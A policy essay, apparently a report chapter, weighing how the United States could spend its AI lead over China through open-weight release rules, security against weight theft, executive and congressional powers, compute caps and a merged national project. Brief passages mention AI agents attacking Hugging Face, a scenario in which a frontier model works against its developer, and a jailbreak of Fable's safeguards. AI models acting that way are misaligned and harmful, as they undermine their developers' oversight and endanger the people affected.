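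Most companies that publish weights keep their training data and much of their code private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Releasing weights also doesn't reveal unpublished methods, so a developer with the finished model still has to work out how to build the next one.

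A release doesn't transfer computing power either. Muse Spark Open fits on two Apple desktop computers, so export limits on data center chips can't stop a Chinese company from running a copy. But running a million copies or training a successor takes far more chips, and the United States keeps its advantage in both.

### Why would a company give its model away?

A company that leads the market earns its money by selling access to its model, so publishing the weights would undercut its main product. A company further behind has fewer sales to lose and may gain more elsewhere. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) explained that big companies want to "commoditize their complements." A *complement* is something customers buy along with a company's own product. If models are cheap, customers have more money to spend on the computers that run them.

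Amazon rents out those computers. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo, the open-weight model that Amazon released on December 1, as part of a race to offer businesses far cheaper AI. Customers can run Ergo on their own hardware, but the free model also helps to advertise Amazon's chips, because Amazon is previewing a faster version that runs on them. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that this version produces 2,200 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service.

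Open weights also attract developers, who build tools and businesses around a model they can customize. Meta requires products that use Muse Spark Open to display "Built with Muse." It also seeks some of the money by requiring a separate agreement with companies that deploy the model and have revenue above $20 million a month.

A company has less incentive to release its weights as it approaches the frontier, because it then has a model it can sell. Meta introduced Muse Wonder a few days before it released Muse Spark Open, but kept Muse Wonder closed. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with GPT-6 Astra. He thinks Muse Spark Open was probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already replaced Muse Spark 1.2.

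Open releases might even slow frontier development. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He now works at OpenAI, which has a lot to lose from competition from free models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Even if Ball is right, the effect would be a poor substitute for pacing, because it would take money from the American leaders without making them spend any more of what remained on safety.

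### How far behind are the American releases?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding, for each open model, the first public closed model that had scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Days behind the closed frontier at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 |
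| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 175 |

A published model doesn't improve by itself, so its lag grows by a day every day. By December 3, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, a difference of about three months.

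American open models had been even further behind before the autumn. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, but China's open models improved faster over the following year. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the American start-up Reflection released Beam, its first model. Without them, Lambert writes, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He places Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, but below Kimi K3. So Meta's model matched what China had published three or four months earlier. It was the best American open model for 47 days, until Amazon released Ergo.

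Other measures, such as Epoch AI's four-month average, put open models further behind. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, possibly because developers tuned open models to the public tests. The gap also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that in October the best open model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

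Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on four of the 12 tests in the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, and Kimi leads on the other eight. Ergo's four are one public test of software engineering and three tests that Amazon wrote itself. On the broadest of Amazon's tests, Ergo solved 65 percent of the tasks and Kimi solved 59 percent. Amazon had an interest in the result, but it kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data, so the lead may be real. If it is, Ergo offers Chinese developers something new in coding.

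### How close to the frontier is too close?

Suppose the best Chinese model is C months behind the closed American frontier, and an American open-weight release is R months behind that frontier. If R is greater than C, China already has a better model, and the release doesn't change the national lead. If R is smaller, the release reduces the lead by at most C − R months.

| How far the American release trails the frontier | Most it can take off the lead if China is 3 months behind | If China is 6 months behind |
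|---|---|---|
| 6 months (roughly Ergo) | None | None |
| 4 months | None | 2 months |
| 2 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| None | 3 months | 6 months |

An American open-weight release therefore gives China a better model only if it is closer to the frontier than China's own best. On Raschka's figures, that means less than about three months behind the best closed models. Even with the six-month national lead assumed earlier, Ergo would shorten the lead by only about a week.

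These are upper limits. If China obtained the weights of a frontier model, it could use a model as good as America's that same day. But it would lack the methods used to build it, so the United States might regain some of the lead with the next generation. The threshold also applies separately to each dangerous ability. If China is six months behind in hacking, an American open model only four months behind in hacking would help it there, even if the model were weaker overall.

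American companies have probably crossed the threshold before. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it was 71 days behind the closed frontier and widely considered the strongest open model in the world.

Suppose the United States has a six-month lead over China, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slow down by not building stronger models for three months. A fourth American company, one month behind them, keeps going. By the end of the slowdown, it is two months past the point where the others stopped and five months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it then publishes its weights, that five-month lead can disappear.

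If Amazon continued from six months behind, it would finish the three months level with the best Chinese developer, so publishing its model would make almost no difference. The danger comes from an American company whose models are behind the leaders' but ahead of China's. Meta was the clearest example in late 2026, and it may fall outside the first round of assessments by the planned Standards Authority. Meta would have stronger commercial reasons to keep a frontier model closed during a pause, because its best rivals would have stopped improving, but nothing would oblige it to do so.

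### The case for publishing

Open weights let researchers outside the big companies look inside a model, retrain it, test whether a safeguard survives, and publish what they find without a company's permission. Embedded evaluators can do some of this at the closed companies, but there are only a few of them and the companies decide what they see. A model six months behind the frontier is recent enough to be useful. Ergo scores about as well overall as public models did in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

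Another argument for open models is about concentrated power. Lambert asks how anyone can trust a single group to govern AI safely. A slowdown agreed by three companies would add to that worry, because they would control both the best models and the pace at which better ones appeared. Open models give everyone else an alternative if the three raise prices or refuse to serve someone.

**If American companies don't release open models, people will use Chinese ones.** Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build frontier models, so they will build on open ones. On this view, ending American releases probably wouldn't slow China but would push those users toward Chinese models. Many already use them. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those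 eight. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, so an American alternative would probably attract users.

This is a good argument for releases like Ergo, which can win users without giving China much, but a weaker one for publishing a frontier model. An American company only has to match Kimi K3.1 Pro to offer a real alternative, and it could do that with a three-month-old model.

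### Options short of a ban

In the summer of 2026, the US government considered banning open models but decided against it, according to Mozilla. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations had signed a letter opposing broad restrictions, Lawfare reports. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from the duty to reduce risks.

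The White House's voluntary framework at first gave the government 30 days to review a strong closed model before release but exempted open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nine days after that report, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed news that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The review would then apply where the threshold suggests it matters, though a company could still decline to take part.

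An open-weight model has to be tested before publication, because the government can block its release but can't reverse it. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the government should have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed." A company can reverse a release only if the model is closed, by switching off access.

The tests also have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3 and did not go far beyond existing open models. The comparison with other open models is close to the threshold used here. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met its own thresholds for release. Such training helps against casual misuse, but it wouldn't hold back a Chinese laboratory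 with its own engineers.

A simpler option is to delay publication until a model is, say, six months behind the best closed models. On current figures that would be stricter than necessary, and it could become too strict or too loose as China's position changed. A better rule would allow publication once a foreign open model had matched the American one, both overall and in the most dangerous subjects. This rule would adjust automatically during a slowdown. It would have restricted Amazon little, since Ergo trailed Kimi on most tests, although Ergo's coding ability might have needed a closer look.

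Companies could also give vetted researchers access to the weights on secure computers and publish the weights later. This would preserve much of the benefit for safety research, but it would do less for start-ups that want to own their models or for anyone who distrusts the people choosing the researchers.

These rules would protect the American lead only from American releases, and China's open models would keep spreading dangerous abilities to everyone else.

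### Distillation and theft

An open release is the only leak that a company chooses. The others can reach better models.

| Leak | What gets out | How recent it is | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The full model and any published methods | Usually months old | The developer, or a release rule |
| Distillation | A model's answers, from which a rival trains an imperfect copy | As recent as the best public model | Closing suspicious accounts; withholding the model |
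| Theft of weights | The full model | As recent as the best unreleased model | Security |
| Theft of methods | The knowledge needed to build later models | As recent as current research | Security and staff who keep secrets |

Distillation is already happening, so the measured gap of three months or more includes its effects. US officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for it, according to Tech Policy Press, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table." Barring those models from the American market might leave their makers with fewer users, but the makers would still have what they learned through distillation.

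Export controls can limit access to closed models, but they can also cut off users they don't cover. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Less than six months later, anyone could download Ergo. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's overall score in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it a month before Ergo. Controls on a single closed model therefore delay access to similar capabilities only until open developers catch up.

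Stolen weights could do far more damage to the lead than any open release so far. A spy could take a model that its developer hadn't released, and the public might not find out for months. Parrack warns that the frontier companies aren't on course to secure themselves against a state and would probably need the government's help. A slowdown gives them more time to improve their security, but it also leaves their best unreleased models exposed to theft for longer. A government that planned to spend three months of its lead could discover too late that China had already erased those months by stealing a model. Until an American company is ready to publish a model better than China's, protecting the closed companies' weights will save more of the lead than stopping releases like Ergo.

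## Who in government could spend the lead, and would the companies have to be merged?

Somebody has to slow all the leading American developers at once to gain much time for securing model weights or making stronger models safe. Slowing only the leader gains no more time than its lead over the next American developer. The president, Congress, a large state such as California, and the suppliers of chips and cloud computing each have part of the power to slow them all.

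| | Power today | Incentives | What it knows about the models | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **President and agencies** | Can hold up releases; no clear power to stop training | Voters would blame the president for a disaster, but Trump wants American dominance | Results of its own tests, mainly of hacking ability | Courts and Congress |
| **Congress** | Can order a slowdown, pay for inspectors or create a single project | Public fear of AI, against fear of China and industry lobbying | Little, unless it holds hearings or demands documents | The president's veto and the courts |
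| **California** | Can regulate companies based there and models sold there | Worried voters, but a budget that gains when AI shares rise | Company reports, including summaries of risks from internal use | Congress, federal lawsuits, and companies that move work elsewhere |
| **Chip and cloud suppliers** | Can delay deliveries or cut off a customer | They earn more when AI grows faster | How many chips a customer has and roughly how hard it runs them | Contracts, antitrust law and regulators |

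### What the president can order today

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which authorizes the voluntary agreements described earlier, also gives the president compulsory powers. The *priority* power lets the president make a company fill defense orders before other customers' orders. The *allocation* power lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to uses that promote the national defense. According to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, the reach of these powers, like that of the voluntary agreements, depends on how "national defense" is defined.

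A president could try to use the Defense Production Act's allocation power to move every company's chips from building stronger models to safety work. But that power has been "largely untested since the Korean War," according to the law firm Jones Walker. To control the general supply of a material to civilians, the president must also find that it is scarce, that defense needs it, and that defense can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption. AI chips are scarce, but the case for a slowdown isn't based on a military shortage. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the act as a way to mobilize industry that could have substantial application to AI. A court might still refuse to let a president use a mobilization law to hold an industry back.

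The act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting could show the government how far apart the American companies are, which public benchmark scores can't, but it doesn't slow any of them down.

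Most of these powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them for five years. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that they had already lapsed in October and November 2025. Agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, so a slowdown that relied on the act would require Congress to keep it in force.

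**Emergency economic powers are less suitable.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the government block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the law bars controls on "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. An American company training a model in an American data center also may not be making a foreign transaction.

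Procurement gives the government influence over companies that want its business. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.25 percent of the company's annualized revenue in October 2026, so losing it would hardly change how fast Anthropic works. The government can do more damage by discouraging others from dealing with a company. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) recounts how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the DPA to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk." According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the company had refused to drop limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power.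 The government tried to use its leverage to remove restrictions on a model, so stronger executive powers wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

### How the White House became a gatekeeper

Trump returned to office promising to free AI from government constraints. The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April and withheld it from general release. Within a month the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House also opposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, but Anthropic replied that compute was "not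 a constraint."

The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but the industry and other officials resisted it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order that Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process:

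1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners."
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order expressly doesn't authorize a compulsory license for developing or releasing a model. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he thought it would stifle innovation.

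Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further. Its letter restricting foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, worldwide. According to David Sacks, as relayed in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a trusted partner had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company added that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

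| Government action in 2026 | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to wider Mythos access | Use by about 70 more organizations | Unclear |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | All customer access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 14 days for some Mythos users; 18 days for Fable |
| Request to OpenAI | Broad release of GPT-5.6 | At least 12 days |
| Review under the June order | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |

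The White House can therefore delay a release in practice, although the reviews are officially voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and notes that OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Still, a company that refused a request after June would have had good reason to expect a letter.

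None of these actions stopped training. Even if every company faced a 30-day review, each could still use its new model internally and build the next one. The June letter also applied to only one company, so an equally advanced rival could keep developing more capable models.

One part of the letter restricted work inside the company by barring Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. Commerce exempted them for Mythos two weeks later, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A similar letter to every developer about model weights would probably slow research across the industry. It would also have a stronger legal basis than a limit on customers, because weights are the technology itself and customers receive only answers. Commerce said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't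 an export. But under a letter about weights, people would have to stop work because of their nationality, and as Rozenshtein notes, this could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. It could also drive foreign talent away permanently.

**The government's tests cover only part of the danger.** The order defines a covered model by its hacking ability. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at AI research might not qualify, although research ability is the main reason for a speed limit. The agencies also lack expertise. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps run the process, has lost a third of its staff. According to S&P Global, a Commerce official told Congress that the department's export-control bureau relies on another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,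 to assess models.

The courts are slow to check this kind of power. A customer sued over the June letter on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The detailed review framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that the order sets no end date for the trusted partners' early access, so a company and the government could restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

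Trump's incentives make a broader slowdown unlikely. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats AI dominance as central to his legacy. He has acted against the threat of hacking, which is immediate and easy to explain, but has rejected pacing AI development.

### Congress and California

Congress has the clearest power to impose a slowdown. A law could limit training directly, and only Congress can create and fund an independent agency to enforce the limit. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Center describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks both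 a standard way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies. A statute could supply both, and the remedies could include letting an agency halt one training run without switching off a product.

Most members of Congress have never seen an unreleased model, so they would depend on agencies and outside evaluators to tell them when a slowdown was necessary. An agency with standing authority could act faster than Congress, which would have to pass a new law for each danger.

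California could regulate the companies based there without waiting for the federal government, and its rules might still apply if they moved a training run to Texas. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised almost all of the pigs. California might similarly bar a company from selling a model there if it had broken a speed limit while developing the model. A company would have to give up a very large market to avoid the rule.

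The federal government would fight such a law. Trump issued an order against state AI laws in 2025, and the White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California has a financial reason to hesitate too. Its budget relies heavily on income tax from people who make money on shares, many of them in technology companies, and a slowdown could cost the state billions.

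### Could the suppliers slow everyone down?

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why compute is a good control point. Regulators can detect large data centers, deny people access to chips, count the chips, and focus on very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, including Google's.

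Stopping chip deliveries would take effect slowly, because the chips already in data centers would keep running. If a company that normally doubles its compute every year received no deliveries for three months, it would end up with about 16 percent less compute than it would otherwise have had. By the square-root rule, its research would then run only about 8 percent slower.

A cloud provider can act much faster by switching off a customer's access. But widespread cutoffs would slow OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they rent much of their compute while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own large data centers. That could put Google in the lead. Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic while building their own models, so they would be holding back a competitor. If several suppliers agreed to act together, they would face antitrust problems much like the developers'.

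The suppliers have little reason to cut customers off, since Nvidia and Oracle both have a large financial stake in OpenAI's growth. Their information may be more useful than their power to withhold supply. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and supplies it, was reportedly the partner that alerted the government to Fable's jailbreak. When a member of Congress asked about this, the Commerce official wouldn't confirm or deny it, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." A law could require cloud companies to report large training runs and refuse any that exceeded a legal limit. Inspectors would still have to visit AI companies that own their own data centers.

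### How a merger creates usable time

The government could merge the companies into a single project if they can't trust one another and it can't supervise them separately. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B, three months ahead of C and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. A alone can delay the American frontier by one month before B catches up. If A and B merge, they can delay it by three months, because C is then their nearest domestic rival. If C joins too and no other American company is ahead of China, the project can use up to six months before a Chinese developer catches up.

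A merger would also pool the companies' chips. By the square-root rule, four equal companies working as one would do research twice as fast as any of them did alone. They could put three quarters of their compute into safety and still improve their models at one company's former speed. But they would first lose time combining their staff, software and different types of chip.

Only the pooling requires a merger. B just has to stop when A does for the three months in the example to be gained, and a binding rule on both companies would be enough to ensure that.

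In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected something close to a merger. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take charge of building AI more capable than people, because it wouldn't leave such a weapon to a start-up. The leading developers and cloud companies would join a project under national security officials, perhaps through contracts like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner wanted the project to build a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could give up some of that lead when safety work needed more time.

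*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings, and consolidation is part of the one in which humanity survives. The leading American company finds that its best model is working against it, returns to a weaker one and loses much of its lead. The president then uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. By the square-root rule, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast, winning back some of the lead spent on safety. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend every step, and the legal part looks optimistic given how little the allocation power has been tested.

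A president probably couldn't force a merger without Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Buying the companies would be expensive, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were worth a combined $2.75 trillion or so on the valuations each used in the autumn of 2026, well over a third of annual federal spending.

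A voluntary merger would have one legal advantage over a pact. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act, so a merged developer could slow down as it liked. But the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the leading AI developers would be an obvious target for enforcement. Even if the Justice Department approved the merger, states and customers could sue to stop it.

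### The case against a single project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded that centralizing Western AGI development would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought a single project would reduce racing among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, and that it could improve or weaken security.

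**A government project might race faster.** In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. A project founded to win a race is unlikely to use its lead to slow down. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was not close to having one, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience.

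China might also treat an American government project as a greater threat than it would several companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project would invite sabotage. In the 2013 race model, when all capabilities are public, five teams with moderate enmity run the same 67 percent risk of disaster as two teams with full enmity. So if merging the companies turned a commercial race into a hostile one between two governments, the added hostility could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

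The hardest objection to answer is that a single project would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner argued that an elected government with a chain of command and constitutional checks is a safer owner of such a technology than a company's chief executive. But Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI might no longer need the cooperation of the soldiers and officials who normally make a coup difficult. Rival companies give a country some protection, since no one leader controls all of the best models. The Center for American Progress already worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, and a single project would let the president do this without going through a company.

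**It is less clear whether a merger would reduce the risk of theft.** Suppose each of four equally advanced companies has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its model weights to a spy in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 59 percent, and any one theft gives the thief a model close to the American frontier. A merged project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 59 percent. But it would attract more spies, and a thief could take the best methods of all four companies at once. The Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from its Los Alamos laboratory to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was closely based on an American design. The government could also help the companies secure their weights without a merger.

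A single project could also commit the whole country to one mistaken approach to safety, with no rival lab to notice the mistake. The project could reduce this risk by maintaining competing teams. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, and the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. But internal teams answer to the same leaders, who can suppress an unwelcome result from their own staff more easily than one from another company.

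### Short of a merger

Several partial arrangements would give the government some of the same benefits:

| Arrangement | Keeps rivals from overtaking? | Pools chips? | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety program | No | Only for safety work | Money, secure premises and the companies' cooperation |
| Compute cap on every frontier developer | Yes, if inspectors catch cheating | No | A law, and inspectors with access to computing records |
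| Joint project for the strongest models, with separate companies selling products | Yes, if nobody else may train such models | Partly | A law and a body to run or supervise the project |
| Full merger | Yes, if every developer ahead of China joins | Yes | Changes to antitrust law, and perhaps trillions of dollars |

A shared safety program spends none of the lead but could get more safety research done in each month of a slowdown. If safety research also follows the square-root rule, four companies that pool their efforts would finish three months of work in six weeks. This estimate is generous because some experiments can't run any faster and companies would hesitate to share their strongest models.

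Unlike a shared program, a compute cap would limit racing directly. If the law let every American frontier developer use at most half of its research compute to build stronger models, each would work at about 71 percent of its former speed and lose three and a half months of progress a year. If Chinese developers progressed at the Americans' former speed, the government could spend three months of the national lead by keeping the cap in place for about ten months. The companies would keep roughly the same ranking and still compete over products and safety. Evaluators would have to count chips and watch for better algorithms.

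The government could also tighten a cap quickly, or lift it if China moved faster than expected. A merger would be much harder to reverse, because the separate companies, with their own staff and investors, would no longer exist. Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946 and did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.
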